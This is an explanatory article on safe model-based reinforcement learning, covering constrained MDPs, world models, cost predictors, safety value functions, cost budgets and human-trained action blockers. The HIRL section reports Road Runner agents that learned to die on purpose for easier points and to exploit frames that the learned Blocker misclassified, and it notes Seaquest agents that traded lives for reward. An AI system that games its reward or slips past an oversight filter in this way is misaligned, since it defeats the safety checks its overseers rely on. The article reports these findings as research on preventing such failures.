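# Learning safety constraints and cost predictors alongside dynamics models in reinforcement learning

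## Why agents learn both how the world changes and what is unsafe

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. The agent may control a robot arm, a car or the switches of a power grid. In safe model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also uses data to learn a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions and a predictor of which situations are unsafe. With both, it can predict that an action would lead to an unsafe situation and reject the action without trying it.

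### Reward, cost and the constrained problem

At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$, which includes everything about it that affects what happens next. For a robot arm, the state includes the angles and speeds of its joints and the positions of the objects around it. The agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ and returns a reward $r_t$, a number that measures progress on the task. The agent's policy $\pi$ is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. Most definitions multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest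 expected return, which is the average return over the policy's possible trajectories, weighted by their probability.

A designer can put safety into the reward as a penalty, but no formula turns a safety requirement into the right penalty before training starts. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post announcing a set of test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the fine is too low relative to the pay, driving recklessly earns more, even after the fines. If the fine is very high, the agent may learn nothing at all, according to Ray, Achiam and Amodei in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind the post.

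Their remedy is to record violations in a separate signal, the cost. The designer picks an acceptable level of cost, and the training algorithm works out how heavily to penalise it. The standard way to write this down is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), for which Ray and colleagues cite Altman (1999):

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma_c^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

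Here $c(s_t,a_t)$ is the cost at one step, $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs, and $d$ is the budget, which a person chooses. The cost can be 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, or it can vary continuously with the distance to the constraint boundary; *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) allows for both. If each collision has a cost of 1 and $\gamma_c = 1$, a budget of 0.1 admits any policy that averages at most one collision in ten episodes. Whether that is acceptable depends heavily on how severe the collisions are. Stricter definitions of safety forbid a violation at any step, or even any state from which a violation is unavoidable.

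In safe reinforcement learning, "cost" covers only the constraint, whereas control engineers use the word for the whole objective that a controller minimises, as Brunke, Greeff and colleagues do in *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021). Ray and colleagues see a practical advantage in separating the cost from the reward. What an agent learns about the reward for assembling widgets is of little use for assembling anything else, but "do not strike a human" applies to every task. Although they offer this as a conjecture, it is a good reason to learn the cost as a separate function.

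### Why trial and error is not enough

The expectations in the formula refer to the real environment, but the agent does not know how that environment behaves and has to learn by acting. In another of OpenAI's examples, a factory robot at the start of training may flail at random and hit someone nearby. The usual exploration rules don't prevent this. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that these rules either choose some actions at random or treat untried actions as promising, and an untried action may destroy the robot.

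In safe exploration, an agent must respect its constraints while it is still learning what they require. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) treats poor performance in early episodes as tolerable, but not constraint violations. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) defines safe exploration as requiring every intermediate policy to be safe, so a method can fail even if its final policy is safe.

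An agent with no information about the system cannot ensure zero violations with high probability. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) therefore assumes that the agent already has a safe baseline policy, for instance one learned from expert demonstrations. Other methods get the missing information from logged data, a simulator or a person who labels examples.

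Learned models let agents apply this knowledge more widely. A cost predictor trained on some violations can identify similar ones, and a dynamics model lets the agent simulate a dangerous action without taking it. *SafeDojo* (2026) argues that robots using model-free methods, which learn from real experience without predicting what comes next, need costly and unsafe exploration, while a model can supply the feedback from imagined trajectories.

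Still, the violations in the training data have to be collected somehow. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) trained one of its models on 2,000 simulated drives in which a car took random actions near an obstacle. A drive ended only when time ran out or the car left the area, so it continued even if the car entered the obstacle, and the data included many failures. These failures did no harm in a simulator, but collecting the same data with a real car would require crashing it before the model could be trained.

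The constraint is also difficult to write down. Engineers often program machines to avoid known disasters. A robot helicopter, for example, can switch to a fixed climbing manoeuvre when it comes too close to the ground. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, this approach works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but it is probably not feasible for an agent running a power grid.

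Nakamura and colleagues add that even a single, familiar failure can be hard to define in code. An engineer can forbid collisions by requiring the distance between robot and obstacle to stay above a threshold. There is no comparable formula for spilling coffee, or for pulling a mug out of a cupboard so fast that the other dishes fall. But a person can see the spill at once in a photograph of the table. So the researchers had a program learn the constraint from images labeled safe or unsafe.

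### Dynamics models and world models

A dynamics model is a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and action:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ until the predictions match the next states in the recorded data. Those states serve as the labels, so nobody has to add any. A cost predictor is harder to train because someone or something has to label what was unsafe.

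An agent can predict several steps ahead by repeatedly feeding the model's latest predicted state back into it with another action. The resulting sequence is called an imagined rollout. Errors carry forward because each later prediction starts from the previous one.

Model-predictive control (MPC) is the classic way to use such rollouts. At every time step the controller does the following:

1. It compares sequences of actions for the next $H$ steps by the states that the model predicts for them, and looks for the best sequence that satisfies the constraints.
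2. It carries out only the first action of that sequence.
3. It observes the state that really followed, and plans again from there.

The agent discards most of each plan and starts the next one from an observed state, so prediction errors don't accumulate beyond one planning horizon.

All this assumes that the agent knows the state. A robot with a camera has only images, and a 128 by 128 pixel colour image contains about 49,000 numbers, most of them irrelevant to what happens next. A world model is a dynamics model that compresses each observation into a much shorter vector, the latent state, using an encoder, and predicts how the latent state changes. In Nakamura and colleagues' simulation experiments, the latent state has 544 numbers.

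DreamerV3, presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), has the parts of a typical world model. Its encoder works with a recurrent network that carries a memory of earlier steps, because one image does not show how fast things are moving or what has just gone out of view. A transition component predicts the next latent state from that memory and the latest action. Smaller networks called prediction heads use the latent state to predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and to reconstruct the image. Given five images and a sequence of actions, the model can generate the next 45 frames.

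DreamerV3 has no head that predicts cost. Adding one is the natural step for safety, and the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes safety cost in its general definition of a world model as one of the things the model may predict.

DreamerV3 also uses its model differently from MPC. It trains its policy on imagined rollouts of 16 steps, and a second network estimates the rewards beyond that point. When the agent acts, it samples actions from the trained policy without planning. This is faster, but Wang and colleagues note that the policy can retain the biases of the imagined experience even when it no longer uses the model.

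### Where the approach came from

Safe exploration was a research topic before deep learning dominated the field. Ray and colleagues trace one definition of safety to Hans and colleagues (2008), in which people label states as safe or unsafe and a safe agent never enters the unsafe ones. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) sketched how a model would help, by extrapolating forward to check whether an action would take the agent outside the region known to be safe. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the problem into a small test environment, and Safety Gym (2019) added 18 larger ones, in which a simulated robot incurs cost for running into clutter.

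Control engineers, by contrast, traditionally started with a given model of the machine and proved that the machine would stay within its limits under any disturbance of a stated size. One form of robust MPC, for instance, plans with tightened constraints so that the real machine stays within the true ones even when it strays from the plan. Such guarantees can fail if the model or the stated bounds are wrong. By the time Brunke and colleagues reviewed the field in 2021, researchers were splitting the dynamics into a known part and a part learned from data. The literature on safe reinforcement learning had grown within a few years from tens of publications to more than a thousand.

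The image-based models came from a third community, model-based deep reinforcement learning, which aimed to perform well with less data. Papers usually cite Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) for latent world models, as *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) does. According to Wang and colleagues, PlaNet then showed that an agent could plan directly from pixels in a learned latent space, and Dreamer, the forerunner of DreamerV3, trained policies on trajectories predicted by its world model.

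Working from images changed which safety constraints agents could handle. Reachability analysis, which control theorists use to find the states from which failure is unavoidable, had in practice handled hand-written collision constraints on a few known variables. Nakamura and colleagues applied it in the latent space of a world model. A classifier on latent states represented the constraint, and the model's learned transitions replaced equations for liquids and loose objects that nobody had in usable form. When they tested the method on a real robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles, it corrected a human operator's movements before the sweets fell out. They caution that even a perfect solution would give an assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

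### From recorded data to an action, and where errors enter

In the bag of Skittles example, the team records images and actions from many attempts, some careful, some random and some that end in a spill. Safety labels mark which images show a failure. The world model learns from all the recordings how the scene responds to the arm, and the cost predictor learns from the labels which latent states are unsafe. When the system runs, the encoder turns the current image into a latent state, and a planner, a trained policy or a human operator proposes an action. The world model predicts the likely consequences, and the cost predictor scores them. If the score is acceptable, the arm carries out the action. Otherwise, a planner considers another candidate, while a safety filter, the component that checks proposals from elsewhere, substitutes an action from a backup policy. The team can then add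 the outcome to the data for the next round of training.

Each of these steps can go wrong, starting with the sensors. In a cooking experiment in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a filter with only an ordinary camera let a pan overheat 85% of the time, while a filter that also had an infrared camera prevented overheating in all 20 trials. The recordings may also contain no examples of some kinds of failure, and some labels may be wrong.

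The encoder can lose a hazard that the camera captured. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) explains the consequence. If a safe state and an unsafe one are encoded as the same latent state, any filter that works from that latent state must either allow a given action in both or block it in both. No improvement to the classifier can separate them.

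In situations unlike its training data, a learned dynamics model can predict a safer future than the real one. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) attributes some safety filters' inability to catch even known kinds of failure to these overly optimistic predictions. A planner makes the problem worse because it searches for the best predicted outcome, and so tends to find actions whose outcomes the model overestimates.

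Wang and colleagues trace the effects of one error in a hypothetical case. A robot approaches an obstacle that has gone out of view, and its latent state loses the obstacle's position. The model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and by the time the sensors detect the obstacle again, a delay in execution leaves too little room to stop. Most prediction errors do not have this effect. They matter for safety when they change a decision, for instance by making an unsafe plan look feasible or ranking it first, and a low average prediction error does not rule this out. The backup policy can also fail, since refusing a dangerous action helps only if the replacement keeps the robot safe.

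## What counts as unsafe: violations, accumulated cost and states beyond recovery

A safety filter can prevent a violation only while the robot still has a safe alternative, so it needs to detect danger early. How early it can do so depends on what its predictor estimates. The predictor may estimate whether a state violates the constraint now, whether a violation will follow within a few steps, how much cost a given policy will accumulate, or how close the robot will come to failure even if it acts as safely as possible. The same state can count as safe under one of these estimates and unsafe under another.

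Suppose a car is driving on a straight road and must not reach position 10, where there is a wall. At each step the car can brake, hold its speed or accelerate. Braking lowers the speed by 1, and the car then moves forward by its new speed. At position 7 and speed 3, braking takes the car to 9 and then to 10, so it crashes. At position 6 and speed 3, braking takes it to 8 and then to 9, where it stops.

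### Violation now

The failure set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the states that violate the constraint now. Control engineers usually describe it with a margin function $l(s)$, which is negative inside the set:

$$\mathcal{F} = \{\, s : l(s) < 0 \,\}$$

For the car, the margin can be $l(s) = 9.5 - x$, where $x$ is the position. It is 0.5 at position 9, the last permitted position, and −0.5 at position 10. For spilled sweets, a learned classifier replaces the formula.

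Someone still has to choose the threshold for failure. In a simulated task by Nakamura and colleagues, a robot arm lifted a green block from between two red ones. The arm was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks, and a block counted as fallen only when it leaned to within 1 radian (about 57 degrees) of the ground plane.

Even a perfect classifier for the failure set labels the car at position 7 safe at any speed, because position 7 is not the wall. A filter that relied on this label alone would intervene only when braking could no longer prevent a crash.

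### Violation within k steps

One remedy is to predict failure a few steps ahead. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) did this in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* because their agents, deep Q-networks (DQNs), kept forgetting disasters. A DQN learns a score for each action from a store of past experience. Once it avoids a catastrophe, examples of that catastrophe become rare in the store, and the agent can drift back to the behaviour that caused it. In a toy game called Adventure Seeker, a player earns more the higher it stands on a hill and dies if it walks off the edge. The DQN quickly learned to stay away from the edge, but after more training it always walked uphill.

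Intrinsic fear adds a second network, the danger model $F(s)$, which predicts the probability of a catastrophe within $k$ steps. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the program files the last $k$ states as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe, and it keeps the dangerous ones for good. The danger model trains on equal numbers of both. Its output lowers the target $y$ towards which the agent adjusts its score $Q$ for the action it took:

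$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\lambda$ is the weight on the fear term. In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a danger model stopped dying within 14 runs.

Much depends on $k$, which Lipton and colleagues call the fear radius. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, they first tried a short radius, and some agents survived for millions of steps while others failed many times. In the bad runs, the danger model gave a nonzero probability only for the last 5 moves before a catastrophe, when it was too late to correct course. They settled on a radius of 20. A short radius causes the same problem for the car. From position 4 at speed 4, even full braking takes it to 7, 9 and 10, so a predictor with $k = 2$ classifies the state as safe even though the crash is unavoidable.

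A long radius causes false alarms because the labels are based only on what the agent did, even if a different action would have been safe. A driver who holds speed 3 at position 6 hits the wall on the second step. The program then labels that state dangerous, although braking would have stopped the car in time. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) built a later fear signal and found that changing its activation threshold produced a range of behaviours that they compare to anxiety disorders.

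Some methods still predict only a few steps ahead. The failure classifier in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* learns from 16-step rollouts in which the world model is given the first 3 steps and predicts the other 13. A fixed horizon is long enough if failure always follows soon after the point of no return. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) explicitly assume that there is a number $H^*$ such that every state beyond recovery leads to a violation within $H^*$ steps, whatever the agent does. $H^*$ is 4 for a car with a top speed of 5, but for most machines it is unknown. Thomas and colleagues tried horizons of 5 and 10 steps with simulated walking and running robots and kept 10, which worked slightly better.

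### Expected cost under a policy

A cost critic has no fixed horizon. It estimates all the future cost that a policy $\pi$ will run up after taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$Q_c^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma_c^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big]$$

The critic estimates the expected discounted cost that a CMDP limits, starting from a given state and action. If a violation costs 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else has a cost, this estimate is the probability of a violation, with later violations counting for less. At $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a certain crash 100 steps away has a discounted cost of only 0.37.

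A cost critic's estimate depends on the policy as well as the state. Suppose a driver brakes with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise holds speed. From position 6 at speed 3, the driver must brake three times in a row to avoid a crash, so the probability of a crash is $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%. A driver who always brakes never crashes from there. From position 7 at the same speed, every driver crashes. A cost critic is therefore the right tool for predicting what this agent will do, but a high estimate may mean either that no driver could avoid the crash or that this one doesn't brake reliably enough. The critic also has to learn new costs each time training changes the policy.

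### Doomed states and the safety value function

The car at position 7 and speed 3 is in a doomed state: it is outside the failure set, but no available sequence of actions keeps it out. To identify such states, a predictor has to consider the agent's best possible behaviour. The safety value function does this by taking the worst margin along the safest trajectory:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ l(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s$$

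If $V(s)$ is negative, the agent has failed or can no longer avoid failing. The value is a minimum, so nothing that happens later can raise it again, whereas a sum of rewards would let a good stretch of driving make up for a crash.

The agent doesn't need to examine whole trajectories to find $V$, because the function satisfies the safety Bellman equation, which links each state to the next:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\, l(s),\ \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big) \Big\}$$

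The margin in the current state is $l(s)$. The dynamics model $f(s,a)$ gives the state that follows action $a$, and $V(f(s,a))$ is the worst margin from there on. The maximum over $a$ selects the safest action, and the outer minimum takes the smaller of the current margin and the worst future margin under that action.

For the car, we calculate the value $V$ backwards from the wall. At position 10 and speed 1, the car has crashed and braking stops it there, so $V = -0.5$. At position 9 and speed 2, the margin is still 0.5, but the best action leads to that crash, so the value is the minimum of 0.5 and −0.5, which is −0.5. At position 7 and speed 3, the margin is 2.5, but the best action leads to position 9 and speed 2, so the value is again −0.5. At position 6 and speed 3, the safest trajectory has margins of 3.5, 1.5 and 0.5, so the value is their minimum, 0.5.

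The same calculation yields a backup policy, which takes the action with the highest $V(f(s,a))$ in every state. The value function also gives an earlier warning than the classifier. In one unsafe sequence from the block-lifting task, the classifier marked only the final observation, at step 28, as a failure, while the value function marked the state as unrecoverable at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

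Definitions differ in how they treat chance. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the robust version from control theory, in which an opponent chooses the worst possible disturbances and $V$ is the margin that remains. Nakamura and colleagues instead average over the next states that their world model predicts. An average can hide a rare failure. For example, an action with a 99% chance of a value of 0.5 and a 1% chance of −0.5 scores 0.49. Nakamura and colleagues note that the worst of several samples, or another measure of risk, could replace the average. Cao and Bansal (2026) point out in *When World Models Lie* that if $f$ is a learned model, the value function can inherit its errors.

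### Why learning needs a discount, and what the discount distorts

Engineers can solve the equation exactly on a grid of states when there are only a few variables. For larger problems, an algorithm starts with a guess for $V$ and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side of the equation. This can settle on a wrong answer. For a car that stays parked at position 5, where the margin is 4.5, the next state is the same as the current one, so the equation becomes $V = \min\{4.5, V\}$. Every number up to 4.5 satisfies it. A guess far below zero everywhere can satisfy the equation in every state, and then the updates never change it.

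The usual remedy comes from Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, and adds a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\, l(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\, l(s),\ \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big) \Big\}$$

For the parked car, 4.5 is now the only solution. In general, the update becomes a contraction, which means that applying it to two different guesses shrinks the largest gap between them to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Repeating the update therefore leads to the same answer from every starting guess. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) uses this property to start from any function.

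However, this solves a slightly different problem. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. A car that can no longer avoid crashing is therefore rated as safer, because the episode might end before the crash. The following values come from solving the car example exactly.

| Position, speed | Outcome with full braking | Margin now | True $V$ | $V$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ | $V$ at $\gamma = 0.99$ |
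|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3 | stops at 9 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 9, 2 | crashes in 1 step | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.40 | −0.49 |
| 7, 3 | crashes in 2 steps | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.11 | −0.46 |
| 4, 4 | crashes in 3 steps | 5.5 | −0.5 | 0.45 | −0.40 |
| 0, 5 | crashes in 4 steps | 9.5 | −0.5 | 1.36 | −0.30 |

At $\gamma = 0.9$, two of the four doomed cars are classified as safe. The error is always an overestimate of safety, because the equation mixes in the present margin, which is never lower than the true value. Filters often intervene at a small positive threshold instead of zero, but that doesn't solve the problem here. The doomed car at position 0 scores higher than the safe car at position 6, so any threshold that stops the first also stops the second. In *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024) object to discounting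 because approximately safe sets "are not, by design, safe".

Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 corrects the signs in the table, although a faster car would need a value even closer to 1. The contraction weakens as $\gamma$ approaches 1, which Chen and colleagues describe as a coupling between stable training and accurate values. They separate the two with a different update, which takes the worst margin over a random number $n$ of recorded steps and includes the current estimate of $V$ only with probability $\delta^n$. Any $\delta$ below 1 keeps the update a contraction, and a second parameter lengthens the recorded stretch to improve accuracy. In tests on simulated and real humanoid robots, they report better safe-set boundaries and margins than with one-step updates. But their value function describes a given policy, so a state can count as unsafe merely because the robot would fall over under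 that policy.

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, multiply each future margin by a positive factor that shrinks with time, and take the minimum. A positive factor doesn't change a margin's sign, so doomed states keep negative values. They work this out for reaching a target and say that avoiding a failure set is analogous. Over an unlimited horizon, however, the shrinking factor reduces every safe state's value to zero, so the value no longer shows whether the car has one metre to spare or fifty.

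Two other approaches avoid the discount. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) works backwards through a limited number of steps, as in the car calculation, so it doesn't need a contraction. Castellano and colleagues keep the unlimited horizon but make the value binary, either safe or unsafe. They prove that the undiscounted equation then has only one spurious solution, in which every state is unsafe, and that every other solution identifies a region where the agent can stay safe forever. To steer training away from the spurious solution, they supply some states known in advance to be safe. Their experiments are preliminary and use a simulated pendulum.

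### Three hard cases

After a robot yanks an open bag of sweets upwards by its closed end, the sweets may still be inside, but no later movement can keep them there. A classifier for the failure set labels the scene safe, and a danger model flags it only if the spill is fewer than $k$ steps away. A correct safety value function is already negative at this point, but the backup policy can no longer prevent the spill, so the filter has to act before the pull.

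Some choices still matter after that point. At position 7 and speed 3, a braking car hits the wall at speed 1, while a car that holds its speed hits it at speed 3. A predictor that only outputs "safe" or "unsafe" gives both actions the same label. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) addresses this by estimating how bad a failure would be from different states and actions, so that a robot can choose the least harmful action when it can't avoid failing.

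A porcelain cup held over a stone floor is a harder case, because there are almost no states between safe and doomed. The value is positive while the robot can keep its grip, but once the cup slips, it is doomed. A fall of one metre takes about 0.45 seconds, or seven steps for a controller that acts 15 times a second. A danger model with $k = 7$ therefore gives its warning when the cup is already in the air. With a larger $k$, its dangerous examples include firmly held cups that look just like the safe ones. Lipton and colleagues suspected that their successful agents benefited from a gradual scale between mild and certain danger, which is missing here. The robust value function can help if the designer counts a slipping grip among the possible disturbances. Holding the cup over stone is then doomed from the start, so the robot can carry it only over something soft. This warning comes from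 the designer's assumption about slips, not from any visible change before the fall.

Other harm builds up gradually, such as wear on a gearbox or heat in a motor. No single step looks dangerous, so a margin that depends only on the current step doesn't detect the buildup. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) recommends limits on cumulative cost in such cases, and gives total energy consumption and overuse of resources as examples. The designer can instead include the running total in the state. If a robot can absorb only two more units of radiation but would absorb three on the way to the exit, it is doomed in the ordinary sense, and the safety value function applies again.

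### Budgets or hard constraints

A CMDP limits cost on average, whereas a hard constraint applies at every step. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, calls the stricter problem a state-wise CMDP. *FISAR* (2020) rewrites a per-step constraint as a cumulative one by giving each violating step in a finite episode a cost of 1, with no discount and a budget of zero. Since costs can't be negative, an average of zero means that violations have probability zero. In this form, the two kinds of constraint differ in whether the budget may be above zero.

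The main argument for a positive budget is that a budget of zero may be impossible to meet. If a car's brakes fail once in a million uses, every policy that drives the car has some chance of a crash, so a zero budget rules out driving. Where random disturbances can push a system into failure from any state, no policy meets a zero budget. The critic by Castellano and colleagues, which outputs 1 whenever unavoidable failure has a positive probability, would then mark every state unsafe, which is correct but useless. A positive budget lets the designer set a level of risk that the system can meet.

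Budgets also suit harms of different severity, since a scratch can be assigned a lower cost than a dent. Cumulative cost still guides an agent that is already violating a constraint, when a rule against any violation no longer helps. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that if some policy can return to the safe region in finitely many steps, the policy with the lowest discounted cost will return too, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1.

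A cumulative cost budget can still permit irreversible harm. If each catastrophe has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01 per episode, a fleet that runs 10,000 episodes a year could have a hundred catastrophes and stay within its limit. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. Optimisation makes this worse because, whenever riskier behaviour earns more reward, the best policy under the constraint uses its whole budget. Agents trained with penalties can also trade safety for reward. In the video game Seaquest, Lipton and colleagues' fearful agents died about as often as ordinary ones but scored higher, perhaps because they had learned that exchanging lives for points was worthwhile.

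The designer can lower the budget to one in a million, but then the cost critic has to learn from events that hardly ever appear in its data. Another option is to make the penalty so large that no reward can outweigh it. Thomas and colleagues calculate how large. They treat a violation as a state that the agent never leaves and in which it pays a penalty $C$ at every step. If rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, safe actions always score higher than unsafe ones when

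$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

The power $\gamma^{H^*}$ appears because an agent in an irrecoverable state can keep collecting reward for up to $H^*$ steps before the penalty starts. For rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H^* = 10$, any $C$ above about 0.11 is enough. This partly solves the problem of choosing a penalty in advance, but $H^*$ depends on dynamics the agent has not yet learned, and the basic result assumes those dynamics are deterministic.

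The objection to relying on expected cost alone is convincing for irreversible harm, but it doesn't rule out budgets for other harms. Recent methods combine budgets with constraints on individual states or actions. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control* turns the remaining budget into a limit on the next action. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) adds the remaining budget to the state and identifies the combinations of state and budget from which the agent can stay within its limit. Its simplest rule subtracts each cost as it occurs and rescales the remainder for discounting. The method guarantees the budget only in expectation, so a designer who wants to rule out a catastrophe still has to add a separate constraint for it.

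## Collecting safety labels from real behaviour

Predictors of present violations, future cost or the safety value function all learn from recorded behaviour labelled to show what was unsafe. The labels can come from a simulator, a sensor, a person who steps in, an expert's example or another trained model. These sources differ in the resources they require and the errors they typically produce. The most useful examples come from situations that nobody wants a real machine to enter.

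### Simulators and sensors

In a simulator, labels take almost no effort to produce. The simulator tracks the positions of the car and the wall, so one line of code can label every state of every drive. But the labels are only as accurate as the simulation. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that people cannot be simulated accurately for many tasks, and that tasks involving people are the most safety-critical.

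On a real machine, a bumper switch can detect and label a collision, and a thermometer can do the same for an overheated motor. Each label applies to one state and arrives when the violation is already happening. A program can also mark the preceding steps as dangerous, as intrinsic fear does, but marking a fixed window labels some safe steps as dangerous. A sensor also misses any hazard it doesn't measure, as the ordinary camera missed the overheating pan. A person usually has to label cases such as spilled sweets or a frightened pedestrian.

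### People who block actions

Saunders and colleagues' scheme, human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL), puts a person between the agent and its environment. At every step, the person sees the current state and the agent's proposed action. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty. The program labels each state-action pair as blocked or not blocked and stores it. A neural network called the Blocker then learns to imitate the person's decisions and takes over for the rest of training. Because the person judges actions before the agent takes them, a careful overseer can collect hundreds of unsafe examples without an accident.

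The researchers tested HIRL on three Atari games, with two of the researchers as overseers, and defined the catastrophes themselves. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Agents without oversight had more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. When a human did the blocking for about four and a half hours and the Blocker then took over, the agents had none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

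The cost in human time follows a simple formula:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours of human time. The person spent more than 99% of that time on safe actions.

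The ratio $\rho$ was as low as 166 only because an agent early in training often tries catastrophic actions. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid them, and the ratio rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. They estimate at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent may need 100 million frames to find all the rooms with ledges it can fall off. Labelling takes longer as the agent improves, which is the main reason they concluded that their implementation would not scale.

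In Road Runner, the Blocker failed in a different way. Agents in this game can learn to die on purpose at a moment that makes them repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. The first version of the Blocker prevented this until, after 16 million frames, the agent found that it could run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. Those frames looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training data, and it failed to block the agent's actions. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues describe the agent's exploration as a random search for inputs that the Blocker misclassifies, with extra points whenever the agent finds one.

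They then went through the 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell by a factor of 20, which suggests that checking the labels of a small data set can help more than collecting new ones.

In a comparison, agents that received the penalty but were not blocked never stopped causing catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues traced this in Pong to the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues had described. A trained agent attempted a catastrophe in about 1.2% of episodes while it was still learning. When the researchers froze its learning, the rate fell to 0.3%, and it reached zero when the frozen agent also always took its most probable action. Keeping the Blocker running is therefore useful even after an agent seems to have learned to avoid catastrophes. The Pong Blocker also stopped agents other than the one it was trained on,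 including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

All three catastrophes were "locally avoidable", meaning that the right action at the last moment prevented them. Losing a point in Pong is different because the decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier, in which case a person who blocks only the final action cannot prevent the loss.

### Adding a dynamics model

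Saunders and colleagues suggested that an agent with a good model of its world might learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, took a first step towards this. They trained a dynamics model on 50 episodes of random exploration and used it for 150 episodes of simple MPC with randomly generated action sequences. A person blocked unsafe actions for at most the first 1,000 steps, and then a learned blocker took over. They then used the successful MPC runs to initialise a model-free agent's policy.

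The model helped by changing the data the blocker learned from, probably because the MPC agent explored more varied situations. It did not check whether an action was safe. The following results come from Island Navigation, a grid world where the agent must not step into the water.

| Human-labelled steps | Accuracy, precision, recall with MPC data | Accuracy, precision, recall with model-free data |
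|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78%, 69%, 100% | 57%, 53%, 98% |
| 750 | 85%, 80%, 92% | 55%, 52%, 100% |
| 1,000 | 89%, 81%, 100% | 78%, 70%, 96% |
| 2,000 | 100%, 100%, 100% | 86%, 78%, 100% |

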